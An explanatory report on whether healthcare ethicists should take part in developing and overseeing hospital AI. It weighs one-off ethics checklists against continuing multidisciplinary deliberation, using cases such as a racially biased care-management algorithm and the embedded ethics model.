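# Healthcare ethicists in AI development and the case for ethics as continuing work

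## What healthcare ethicists do and how they came to AI

A healthcare ethicist is trained to analyse moral questions in medicine and advise clinicians, patients and institutions on them. Many work in hospitals, where they usually advise on individual patients, such as whether to withdraw a ventilator or who may decide for someone who has lost the capacity to do so. Some bioethicists and clinicians now argue that healthcare ethicists should also help develop and oversee the artificial intelligence (AI) that hospitals use, and should continue that work after a system goes live. They object to organisations' habit of checking a project against AI ethics guidelines once and then treating the ethics as finished.

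Weiner, Dankwa-Mullan and colleagues argued against that habit in a 2024 preprint, *Ethical Challenges and Evolving Strategies in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, and published a revised version under the same title in *PLOS Digital Health* in 2025. Their argument relies on what ethicists already do in hospitals, which is unfamiliar to most people outside medicine.

### Advising on a patient's case

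Clinical ethics consultation is a hospital service in which ethicists advise on a particular patient's case when those involved are uncertain or disagree. In the United States, the professional standard is *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), now in its third edition. According to the draft ASBH circulated before publication, the consultant first identifies the ethical question, reads the medical record and any relevant guidelines, and talks with the patient or family and the staff about the facts and what each of them values. The consultant then explains which options are ethically acceptable and why, and may make a recommendation.

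Most recommendations concern procedure, such as trying to reach the patient's daughter, assessing whether the patient has capacity, or holding another family meeting in a week. Where several options are acceptable, consultants should not impose their own preference. ASBH warns that the service should never act as "the ethics police" and says allegations of misconduct should go elsewhere. It also wants patients, relatives and staff involved in a case to be able to request a consultation, and the attending physician should not be able to veto the request. Consultants should decline to give quick informal opinions on an ongoing case, because the person asking may know only part of the story.

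Much of an ethicist's daily work is reading and telephoning. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of what such services report achieving, describes a service with two ethicists, one of whom has a doctorate in philosophy. Nurses flag the cases. An ethicist then reads the charts, contacts the physician, checks that the family has understood what the staff told them, holds a care conference with everyone if that seems useful, and records each contact in the patient's notes.

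No single degree leads to this job. Ethicists may also be physicians, nurses, social workers or chaplains, and some come from law or philosophy. ASBH asks for knowledge of the main ethical theories, consent and decision-making capacity, health law, and the hospital's policies, along with practical skills such as running a tense meeting. On a small consulting team, every member needs basic competence in all these areas, and each area needs at least one member with advanced competence. Someone who consults alone needs advanced competence in all of them, which in practice means a fellowship or long supervised experience.

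Many of the people who do the work fall well short of that. *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, a comparison of American and Japanese practice, cites an older US survey in which about 29,000 people handled some 36,000 cases a year, little more than one each, and 95% of them had no formal graduate-level training in ethics consultation. The yearly total has since risen to about 68,000 cases, but the median hospital still has only three a year. Ellen Fox, who led the older survey, told Relias Media in *Data Show Larger-Than-Expected Market for Ethics Consultation Training* that academic medical centres often employ professionally trained ethicists, but that such centres are a small fraction of US hospitals. In *From statutory mandate to institutional integration* (2026), a national survey of healthcare ethics committees in Israel, 55% of members had received no ethics training. Anyone who proposes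 to put "a healthcare ethicist" on an AI project should therefore ask what training the candidate has had.

### Committees, and the gaps between them

A hospital ethics committee is a standing group. *The Care Dialog*, an article on the ethics of care, lists its traditional tasks as training staff, drafting guidelines and holding case conferences on the ward. In the United States, whole committees also used to take on individual cases, but ASBH no longer supports this. It found that some hospitals were relying on the number of people in the room to make up for skills that none of them had. A full committee is also too slow and too public for most bedside disputes. The committee can still advise the ethics consultants, and it can decide certain cases itself, such as those of patients who cannot decide for themselves and have nobody to speak for them.

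A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, has a different job and much more power, because research on people can't start without its approval. Its members usually come from a mix of backgrounds. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (2026), an interview study of Tanzanian committees that review AI health research among other things, one member listed priests, social workers and pharmacists alongside doctors and nurses. Another member valued that the committee's decisions are final, though some participants reported that higher authorities sometimes step into the approval process and delay it. These committees review studies, however, so software that a hospital simply buys for routine care may never come before one.

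Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021) estimated from a national survey, reported in *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, that 97% of US general hospitals have some kind of ethics programme. Nearly all of these programmes cover clinical ethics, but only 26.2% cover business ethics and 12.6% research ethics. Compliance officers and human resources staff typically handle business questions, the IRB handles research, and these offices tend to work in isolation. An AI system can raise clinical, business and research questions at once, because people train it on patients' records, sign a contract for it and use it at the bedside.

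It also raises them for thousands of patients together, which makes it an odd fit for a service designed around one patient at a time. ASBH uses pacemakers to distinguish clinical ethics consultation, which covers whether to switch off a particular patient's device, from organisational ethics, which covers whether the hospital should switch off pacemakers in general, and under what rules. In organisational work, the ethicist reads the literature, talks to administrators and perhaps helps to rewrite a policy. Most questions about AI are organisational, and the third edition adds competencies for that work. Even so, ASBH's list of two dozen typical concerns in healthcare ethics, drawn from earlier publications, ranges from end-of-life decisions to uncooperative behaviour but does not include software.

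The profession has expanded quickly into new work before. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *After 20 years concerns about hospital ethics consult services remain*, hospitals developed consultation services in the 1970s, and these were established practice by the late 1980s. *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016) reports that only 1% of US hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983. As the services grew, people worried about training and quality, and they became alarmed after Fox's survey of 1999–2000, the first to cover all US general hospitals. Expansion into AI could easily raise the same concerns.

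### AI in hospitals, and where the ethicists come in

Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, the largest medical complex in the world, what AI was doing there or might soon do. Many of the uses they described were clerical, such as summarising charts, writing up a visit from a recording of the conversation, predicting which patients will miss appointments, and helping doctors to answer messages. Other tools inform treatment, including one that estimates how frail a patient is before surgery and one that searches a large database of past patients to compare the results of two drugs. Participants also said that a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had failed because poor testing across different settings led to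 so many alarms that staff stopped trusting it. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools Before Use*, adds software that reads medical images and algorithms that process insurance claims.

Companies make many of these systems. Epic, which sells electronic health records, built both the drug-comparison tool and the sepsis model. Hospitals and universities build others, and one developer in Houston described a hospital project to bring specialist advice on suspected child abuse to places without specialists.

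Choices that look technical can raise moral questions in such systems. Weiner and colleagues retell the well-known case of a widely used algorithm meant to find the patients with the greatest medical need. Its makers used past healthcare costs as the measure of need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm gave them the same risk scores as white patients who were much less sick. Correcting for this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Whether cost is a fair measure of need is the sort of question about justice that ethicists study.

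Ethicists have mostly been absent from work on medical AI. Sophia Fantus, who reviewed 36 empirical studies of the ethics of medical AI with two colleagues, told Relias Media in *Ethics Involvement Is Needed with Medical Artificial Intelligence* that few of the research teams had included anyone trained in ethics. The studies also disagreed on what counted as an ethical issue. In Houston, participants told Ulizio and colleagues that ethics was not discussed enough during development, and suggested embedding bioethicists in development teams. The sample was small, gathered over three video calls, and most of the people invited did not take part, but the suggestion came from a group in which developers outnumbered ethicists eight to one.

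### How guidelines reach a developer

Governments, professional bodies and academics publish AI ethics guidelines, which set standards for AI systems and their makers. Most cover similar principles, such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. A developer may meet these as a bare list or in a more compact form such as SHIFT, which stands for sustainability, human centredness, inclusiveness, fairness and transparency. SHIFT came out of a review of 253 articles. In the counts Weiner and colleagues reproduce from that review, bias in algorithms and data came up 89 times and collaboration between disciplines 6 times, so the literature covered what can go wrong far more than who should work together to address it.

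Some guidelines do address the organisation. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the AI Code of Conduct of the National Academy of Medicine, a US advisory body. Under the code, health systems should set up oversight teams that include clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and patient representatives. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has turned similar principles into evaluation checkpoints at successive stages of a tool's life.

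Guidelines have often become checklists by the time they reach software developers. A team completes a fixed list of questions or requirements to show that its system meets the guideline. Research funders use something similar. One US programme for AI in ageing research asked grant applicants how, if at all, they would protect privacy, address bias, advance health equity and protect vulnerable participants. Anna Wexler of the University of Pennsylvania, who analysed the answers with colleagues, told Kusterbeck that two-thirds of applicants promised extra protections for people unable to consent, but few explained how they would identify those people.

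### The position and its three claims

Weiner and colleagues hold that ethics is a process of moral decision-making that continues after someone has consulted a guideline. They say organisations should hold regular discussions across professions and include "trained healthcare ethicists". This report uses "multidisciplinary deliberation" for such scheduled discussions, in which ethicists, developers, clinicians, managers and patients reason together towards a decision. Embedded ethics, a related proposal from a group in Munich, goes further by placing an ethicist (or a social scientist trained in ethics) inside the development team from the start.

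The four authors broadly represent the kinds of people they want involved in AI development. William Nelson directs an ethics programme at Dartmouth's medical school, Saeed Hassanpour builds medical AI there, Irene Dankwa-Mullan is a physician who works on health policy, and Ellison Weiner belongs to Dartmouth's centre for AI in healthcare. One practical reason they give for continuing ethics work throughout development is that bias audits typically take place early and leave the later stages unchecked. They also report a disconnect between developers and ethicists, which they attribute to the demands of engineering.

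Weiner and colleagues do not test their recommendation, which takes up a few sentences near the end of a review of other people's work. The journal labelled the 2025 version "Opinion". In that version they dropped the word "trained" and said that organisations should integrate "input from healthcare ethicists". This is a looser requirement than taking part, since a written memo would count as input. They call for long-term studies of how AI affects patients and clinical work, but they propose no study of whether the discussions they recommend make any difference.

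The position contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One claim is that checklists are not enough. Supporting it requires evidence that teams complete their lists in good faith and still miss important things. The claim doesn't specify who should catch what the list misses. A hospital could accept it and give that job to its nurses, a panel of patients or an improved quality department.

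Another claim is that ethicists should be present. Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, told Kusterbeck that ethicists, unlike data scientists or clinicians, are trained to determine what should be done and not just what can be done. That describes the aim of their training, but it doesn't show whether a team with an ethicist notices more, or chooses differently, than an equally thoughtful team without one. Zimmer adds that ethicists would first have to learn how developers build and train these systems, so a good record at the bedside is not enough to qualify them.

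The boldest claim is that outcomes improve as a result, but Weiner and colleagues write only that their strategies "could" make AI more clinically valuable and more trustworthy. A better outcome might mean a documented change to a system's design, or it might mean fewer patients harmed, which is much harder to show. The first two claims could hold even if patients were no better off. For example, an ethicist could sit in every meeting, spot a problem that the checklist had missed, and persuade half the team, and the company could still release the product unchanged.

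## What a checklist can do and what it misses

The argument against treating ethics as a form to complete once has four premises: principles need interpretation, they conflict, many problems appear only while a team is building the system, and systems change after someone has approved them. If they are true, a team can fill in its checklist honestly and still release a system that harms patients. The premises are fairly secure, but some are objections to any checklist, while others are objections only to completing one once.

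### The four premises

*AI Ethics beyond Principles*, a 2025 article on evaluating AI in healthcare, cites one prominent set of principles from 2018: beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that people agree on such principles largely because they are vague. Reasonable people hold incompatible views of what "fairness" or "dignity" requires, and this stays hidden until somebody has to turn the word into a requirement for a particular system. Agreeing on the principle doesn't help much then, because each step from principle to rule to technical requirement needs its own justification. Developers are mostly left to take those steps as they see fit.

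Someone could interpret the principles beforehand and write the results into the checklist, roughly as medicine does. According to Mittelstadt, clinicians seldom reason from high-level principles and instead work within hospital policies that already take those principles into account. This works well when the same question recurs. It is much harder to do for a checklist meant to cover every AI system, because what counts as fair differs between a model that predicts missed appointments and one that rations nursing care.

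Principles also conflict. *Embedded ethics*, the Munich group's proposal (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022), mentions that openness about how a model works can expose a company's intellectual property. Privacy can conflict with fairness too. A developer who deletes patients' race from the data to protect them can no longer check whether the model works worse for one race. No accepted ranking of principles settles such cases. A list can even make the conflict harder to see, because a team that handles items one at a time may not notice that its answer on privacy has made fairness impossible to check.

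Timing is also a problem. McLennan and colleagues observe that ethics committees regularly see a medical AI system only when it reaches clinical trials, after developers have finished much of the work. By then, developers have chosen the data and the outcome to predict, and changing either may mean starting again. A system that deserved its approval may also stop deserving it as patients, data or clinical practice change.

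A hospital could address the points about timing and later change by completing its checklist several times. Repeating it would not resolve the points about interpretation and conflict, because somebody still has to decide what the words mean and which principle takes priority.

### Why principles worked better in medicine

The principles of AI ethics closely resemble those of medical ethics, which have worked tolerably well in medicine. But Mittelstadt argues that medicine had four advantages that AI development lacks.

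One difference between medicine and AI development is that medicine has a common aim. Doctors are supposed to promote the patient's health, and they owe patients a fiduciary duty, which means putting the patient's interests first. Companies and their employees owe that kind of duty mainly to shareholders. AI development has no equivalent of the patient, so weighing interests becomes a competition between parties who want different things.

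Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, in 1847, took a rather paternalistic approach to doing good and avoiding harm, and respect for patients' own choices came later. Some of the profession's rules followed its worst failures, as the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi medical experiments. Software developers come from many fields and have no comparable account of what a good developer does. They may never see the people their decisions affect.

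Medicine's remaining advantages are its methods and accountability. Medicine has developed review committees, licensing and professional boards that turn principles into everyday requirements. Methods for building values into technology exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities, where people are more receptive to them than in companies. A doctor who behaves badly can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence. Most countries don't license software engineers, and although the main professional associations can expel a member, that person can keep working.

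Mittelstadt supports the point about accountability with research on codes of ethics. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes found no discernible effect from merely having one. Codes made a difference when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. This is probably the paper's most useful evidence for anyone designing a checklist, because it suggests that enforcement matters more than wording.

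McLennan and colleagues accept the four differences but argue that the problem is less severe for medical AI, because its developers can adopt medicine's aims and values, especially if clinicians and ethicists bring these into the project early. The reply is strongest on the common aim, since a hospital and the company building its sepsis alarm both want fewer patients to die of sepsis. It is weaker on history, because people don't absorb a profession's norms just by working near it. One AI researcher in a focus group study discussed below had studied ethics at medical school but "never paid attention" to it while doing machine learning.

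The reply is weakest on accountability. Calling a product "medical" doesn't license its developers or release the company from its duty to shareholders. McLennan and colleagues concede much of this. They expect companies to sometimes ignore ethics when it conflicts with commercial incentives, and think some form of enforcement will at times be necessary. The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, in 2024, but the Act mostly puts duties on organisations and doesn't change the position of individual developers.

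### Hundreds of tools, little testing

Since 2019 people have done a great deal of work on the missing methods. By March 2024 a catalogue kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed 703 tools for trustworthy AI. In *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) set out to assess such tools in healthcare. They searched for existing reviews, screened 4,284 records and kept 17, eight on health and nine on AI in general. Each review covered between 6 and 121 checklists, toolkits, frameworks and other aids.

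A survey of 17 reviews found more than 46 terms for AI ethics tools, few of them defined. Some reviewers treat a toolkit as a collection of tools, while others call it a kind of tool. "Framework" may mean a practical procedure or a conceptual model, and is sometimes just another word for a guideline. This makes it hard for a hospital that wants to buy or adopt a tool to tell from the label what it contains. Only three of the 17 reviews reported who had made the tools, and in those three, private companies had been the most active.

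Kijewski and colleagues identify four barriers to adoption. Many tools require a lot of skill, time and money. The tools come with little instruction, and one of the reviews found that over 80% of toolkits had no educational material on using them in an organisation. There are few agreed ways to measure success, and many of the people who might use the tools don't know about them. Most tools are for designing and developing a system, and very few help anyone monitor a system in use, when a one-time check is weakest.

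Most tools come with no sign that their makers followed a formal method. One of the health reviews found none that explained how its makers had ensured validity or reliability, or how usable it was in practice. Another found that fewer than a third directly address how to tell whether using them has succeeded. Kijewski and colleagues conclude that little is known about whether the tools do what their makers intend.

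The findings of their review are less definite than its title, which suggests that box-ticking has been shown to fail. Hardly anyone has checked whether these tools work, so they may work better or worse than critics suppose. An organisation that adopts one should treat it as untested, and the same caution applies to putting an ethicist on the team.

### An algorithm that could have passed

The care-management algorithm that Weiner and colleagues cite illustrates how a competent team might satisfy a reasonable checklist and still go wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, and records of what later happened to the patients, which outsiders rarely get. They studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose people for a programme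 offering extra nursing attention and appointments. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The developers had left race out of the inputs, and the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, for reasons that may include poorer access to care, lower trust in it and discrimination.

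Weiner and colleagues quote a simulated rise in the Black share of selected patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues produced it by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, where the effect was smaller. Changing only what the model predicted, from total cost to active chronic conditions, raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%.

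The table sets some plausible checklist items against the answers that the team could truthfully have given.

| Plausible item | Truthful answer |
|---|---|
| Have you removed race from the inputs? | Yes. |
| Are the predictions equally accurate for Black and white patients? | Yes, roughly, for cost, which is what the algorithm predicts. |
| Do you have reliable data on the outcome? | Yes. Insurance claims record costs in detail. |
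| Does the method follow accepted practice? | Yes. An industry comparison of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them on predicting cost. |
| Does a clinician consider the patient before enrolment? | Yes. Doctors receive information about high-scoring patients and decide whether the programme would help. |

The clinician's review, which sounds like the strongest safeguard here, corrected very little of the bias when Obermeyer and colleagues measured it. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

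A better checklist could have caught the algorithm's racial bias by including a comparison of how ill Black and white patients were at the same score. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that manufacturers should run basic audits before a product reaches patients, including one for "parity of predictions". But this algorithm already had parity in predicting cost, so someone first had to ask whether cost was the right thing to compare. Cost must have looked like a sensible choice to the manufacturer, since the programme existed partly to save money.

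It is unknown whether an ethicist would have asked, as the study did not compare teams with and without one. The people who found the bias worked at schools of public health and business and at two Boston hospitals. They found it by analysing data that an ethicist in a meeting would probably not have had. But researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs. Anyone who knew this, whether an ethicist, a health economist or a nurse, might have objected on hearing that the algorithm predicted cost.

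The flaw was also fixable. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the existing model and training process but changed what the model predicted to a mixture of cost and health. This cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

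### The case for lists

Critics of checklists usually have in mind lists of yes-or-no questions. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) found that most existing AI ethics checklists take this form, and set out to write a different kind. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, first in interviews and then in workshops where participants marked what they would change or find difficult in the draft items.

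The practitioners described fairness work that depended on chance and a few determined people. One data scientist said that now and then an engineer would notice something that looked unfair and discuss it with colleagues. Another participant had become the "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no set point for raising concerns. Several worried that speaking up would hurt their careers. The practitioners wanted a list mainly because it would make raising problems part of the job. Even a crude list can protect a junior employee who wants to ask an awkward question, a benefit that the argument from vague principles leaves out.

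Participants also saw dangers in checklists. One said that an item requiring the team to meet some number would be easy to game without making anything fairer. Another recalled that colleagues used to complete a security checklist and assume that they were safe. Madaio and colleagues therefore left out thresholds and wrote items that call for work and conversation. One item is to "scrutinize" the team's vision of the system for possible harms to different groups and for trade-offs between benefits and harms. Another is to seek the views of people whom the system will affect and of experts in the subject. The researchers arranged the items by stage, from first idea to changes after launch, so that teams could use them when work already paused.

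Their model was structural engineering, where teams use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can name in advance. In aviation, checklists more often serve as memory aids. Their misuse contributed to several airline crashes in the 1980s, and researchers found that pilots skipped or combined items when they thought other checks made them redundant. Manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them. AI teams face a similar problem. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, starts from the difficulty that general-purpose resources often lack the relevance or detail a particular team needs.

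In their 2020 study, Madaio and colleagues recorded what practitioners wanted from a checklist and what they feared. They did not test whether teams that used the checklist built fairer systems, and left that question to later pilot studies.

Surgery has the outcome data that AI ethics lacks. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist, designed to improve surgical teams' communication and the consistency of care, in eight hospitals from Toronto to Ifakara, Tanzania. The study covered more than 7,600 patients, The Hospitalist reported in *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths*. After the checklist was introduced, complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

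Results on that scale made the surgical checklist famous, but a larger study did not reproduce them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and the three months after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

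Several explanations could reconcile the two studies. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Both studies compared results before and after hospitals adopted the list, so something else may have changed in the eight hospitals at the same time. Or staff in Ontario may have completed the list without having the conversations it was meant to start. That last explanation would support the case for discussion, and it fits research that Madaio and colleagues cite. In that research, surgical lists tend to work better when staff help design them, and nurses have felt more able to speak up in hospitals that used the lists. But the two studies can't show which explanation is right.

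The comparison with surgery also applies only partly to AI. Much of a surgical checklist covers steps that everyone agrees should happen, such as confirming the patient's identity, but nobody on the care-management project had forgotten a known step.

### What developers ask for

Medical AI developers seem to want both checklists and ethicists they can consult. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on two online focus groups with 13 developers and researchers from five US academic institutions. Most had learned about ethics informally, from published papers, social media, supervisors or journal reviewers' comments. One participant, who had ignored ethics since medical school, admitted to not knowing "what the problems are" and asked for a checklist as a starting point. Another said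 that a team without a bioethicist might lack appropriate checks and balances. A third preferred to concentrate on accuracy and didn't regard ethics as part of the work.

The person who asked for a list had a good reason, because someone who can't yet recognise an ethical problem won't know when to call an ethicist, and a list at least gives them some places to look. But a list written by people who share the same blind spots may leave out the important one. Fantus and colleagues suggest that institutions draw up sample lists covering, for instance, how well the data represent patients, whether people can explain the model, and privacy. These are sensible headings, but none covers the choice to predict cost.

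This was a pilot study, and more than half of the participants were graduate students or research assistants. The facilitator also began by describing her background in clinical ethics and bioethics, which may have made people more likely to say they wanted a bioethicist. The finding that some developers would welcome one is still useful, because the Munich proposal depends on their cooperation.

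### When a list supports discussion

A checklist is most likely to support discussion when its items can't be answered with a yes. A team can say yes to "Do you have reliable data on the outcome?", but "What does this outcome stand for, and for which patients is it a poor measure?" requires someone to write an answer that a colleague can dispute. For the care-management algorithm, the honest answer would have been that cost stood for need, and the obvious next step would have been to ask whose needs were not being paid for.

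Several people with different knowledge should answer the checklist together, while the team can still change what the system predicts or whom it is for. They need to record disagreements, and someone must have the authority to delay the release while the team resolves them. If the purpose or the data change, the earlier answers no longer apply and the team should go through the items again.

A checklist has replaced discussion when one person fills it in alone shortly before a deadline, or when managers treat a completed form as permission to proceed. Scores and thresholds encourage this because a team can aim for the number. A tick is still enough for some items, such as whether the team has encrypted patients' records, and it leaves more time for questions that need debate. The difficulty is telling the two kinds of item apart. A team with no training in ethics may well treat the choice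 of outcome as a technical item, as the makers of the care-management algorithm appear to have done.

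## Choosing the ethicist and deciding where they sit

Somebody near the project has to notice when a choice that looks technical is also a moral one. An organisation that wants an ethicist to do this must first decide how much machine learning the ethicist needs to know, how close they will sit to the developers, who will pay them, and what happens when the developers disagree with them. The Munich group's embedded ethics proposal covers most of these decisions but doesn't settle who pays.

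### What the ethicist needs to know

McLennan and colleagues want the ethicist to have expertise in ethical analysis, experience of applying it, and a basic understanding of both the technology and the clinical field that will use it. The ethicist doesn't need an ethics degree. Someone trained in sociology, anthropology or the philosophy of science could qualify if that training dealt with ethical issues in science, technology or medicine. This makes the post easier to fill, but it also means a candidate's degree or job title is a poor guide to what they can do.

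How much machine learning an ethicist needs to know depends on the decisions they have to follow. Zimmer told Kusterbeck that ethicists needn't become computer scientists, but should be able to discuss machine learning, data governance and algorithmic decision-making. It also helps to know how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, oversees AI tools. On the care-management project, an ethicist could have questioned the use of cost as the prediction target without writing any code, if they knew about the racial gap in spending and understood that developers choose what a model predicts separately from its inputs.

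Engineers soon notice when an ethicist knows too little about their work. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, analysed what went wrong in more than 70 ethics workshops that they and others ran for engineering teams at Google between 2019 and 2025. In one workshop, the lead facilitator misdescribed the architecture of the team's own system, and several engineers visibly withdrew. A second facilitator, who knew the field better, admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held, and the team rejoined the discussion. Other workshops didn't recover from such errors. Words such as "deontology" also put engineers off, as did facilitators who seemed naive about commercial pressure.

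Google's programme looks for facilitators who know both ethics and engineering, but the rescue suggests it would be easier to pair two people who each know one field well. Whoever does the job also has to be persuasive. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) argues that ethicists inside organisations succeed only if they can convince colleagues that ethical limits on a system matter.

Bioethicists have had few opportunities to learn about AI. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) report in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* that a 2017 review of ethics training listed 66 empirical studies and 106 courses, none of which offered targeted training on AI in healthcare. As part of iRECS, a European research project, they designed a three-hour session for members of research ethics committees and ran it in France and South Africa.

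Participants receive a two-page checklist and a glossary beforehand. The checklist has eight chapters, which cover:

- what the AI does in the project
- whether people can explain its results and reproduce them
- how the team collects and protects data
- whether the system treats different groups fairly
- whether anyone could attack it or use it to make a biological weapon
- who supervises it and answers for its errors
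- whether it helps patients and respects their choices
- what it may do to society, the economy and the environment

The glossary explains twelve terms, including "fine-tuning", "hallucination" and "synthetic data". Trainers spend the first hour explaining the technology and its ethical problems. In the second hour, groups review invented research projects, and in the third they compare their findings.

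The three invented projects are an AI coach meant to prevent relapses of major depression, a project that helps a network of hospitals diagnose breast cancer, and one that uses AI to design drugs and simulates hypothetical variants of a virus, which somebody might misuse to make a weapon. Trainees have to pick out the serious concerns and recommend what to do about them, which is harder than listing everything that could go wrong. The trainers also warn that a completed checklist can make a project seem ethically sound when it isn't.

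Aucouturier and Grinbaum report encouraging comments from participants about the checklist, but no measure of whether trained members later noticed more. Three hours of training may be enough for a committee member to ask sensible questions about a research proposal, but it is not enough for someone who has to follow a team's design decisions for a year. The glossary has no entry for the outcome that a model predicts, and the makers of the care-management algorithm chose the wrong one. McLennan and colleagues suggest internships and programmes that train people in both fields, with time to learn during the project as well as before it.

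An employer can test candidates with little effort by giving them a two-page description of a real model and asking what it predicts, what that outcome stands in for, and which patients the model might serve badly. A developer and a clinician should both hear the answers.

### Nine points of guidance

McLennan and colleagues condense their proposal into nine points, which in plain words are:

1. Anticipate, identify and address ethical issues as they arise during development.
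2. Work on those issues together with the development team, and keep returning to them.
3. Hold regular exchanges, formal or informal, between ethicists and technical staff.
4. State which ethical theories an analysis relies on.
5. Justify those theories, and the positions that follow from them, by the project's specific goals.
6. Settle at the start how the team makes decisions.
7. Look for ways to be open about the analysis within the limits of confidentiality and intellectual property.
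8. Choose people who can analyse ethical questions in practice and who understand the basics of the technology and the clinical field.
9. Give them opportunities, before and during the project, to learn what they lack.

An organisation could follow all nine and still ignore all of the ethicist's advice, because none of them gives the ethicist any power. McLennan and colleagues intended this, because they think that having embedded ethicists govern development would get in the way of open discussion with developers. In *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* (2025), Tigard, who co-wrote the proposal, describes telling project teams, "We're not here to police you." ASBH takes much the same view of ethics consultants in hospitals.

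The demand for regular exchanges is the most useful of the nine, because it rules out a common arrangement in which developers call an ethicist when they see a problem. Developers need an ethicist partly because they can't reliably see the problems themselves. McLennan and colleagues want the team to agree in advance how often and where to meet and who will attend, and to review the arrangement from time to time.

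### Five places to put an ethicist

Organisations have roughly five positions to choose from. The table gives a rough comparison, assuming an equally competent person in each.

| Position | Cost | Access | Independence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team member | High: most or all of a salary for one project | Sees decisions as the team makes them | Low if the project pays | Comes to share the team's assumptions |
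| Regular visitor | Moderate: some hours each month | Sees what the team brings to meetings | Higher if another institution pays | Misses what happens between meetings |
| In-house consultation service | Moderate: many teams share a small staff | Sees the teams that ask for help | Outside the team, but on the same payroll | Teams that most need help don't ask |
| Committee member | Low: a few hours per meeting | Sees documents, often late | Fairly high towards the team, lower towards the institution | Meets the system when it is nearly finished |
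| Outside adviser | Varies with the fee and the task | Sees what the client discloses | High on paper, weaker if the adviser wants more work | The client uses the adviser's name and ignores the advice |

McLennan and colleagues think the ethicist should ideally be a dedicated member of the team. Their example is Jeantine Lunshof, a philosopher at Harvard University's Wyss Institute, which develops technology inspired by biology. She attends lab meetings, co-writes papers and helps draft research protocols. Her Wyss Institute staff profile, *Jeantine Lunshof*, describes her as a full-time ethicist "on the workfloor of the lab".

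Few candidates will be as well prepared as the ethicist Jeantine Lunshof. In the Wyss Institute interview *Jeantine Lunshof on Collaborative Ethics*, she recalls training as a nurse after a first degree in philosophy, then spending nearly ten years in a cancer research unit while continuing her philosophy studies. She had been working with the geneticist George Church since 2006 when she formally joined the institute in 2019. Before joining a team's discussions, she reads the scientific literature until she understands why the team is asking its questions.

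Her account also shows the limits of the arrangement. Her weekly office hour has run to more than three hours, and she says she could not keep up if everyone at the institute asked for help. Universities have no established job for an ethicist like Lunshof in either philosophy or chemistry departments, so an organisation that wants one may have to create the post. Her experience, mostly in genetics and biological engineering, is good evidence that scientists can accept an ethicist as a colleague for many years, but weaker evidence about a company racing to release a diagnostic tool.

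If money is short, McLennan and colleagues would accept an ethicist who works elsewhere and regularly joins the team's meetings, in person or online. The risk is that developers might make important decisions in informal conversations when the ethicist isn't there. *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, a set of methods for this kind of work, also recommends that the ethicist attend regular team meetings and, where possible, work in the same place as the team.

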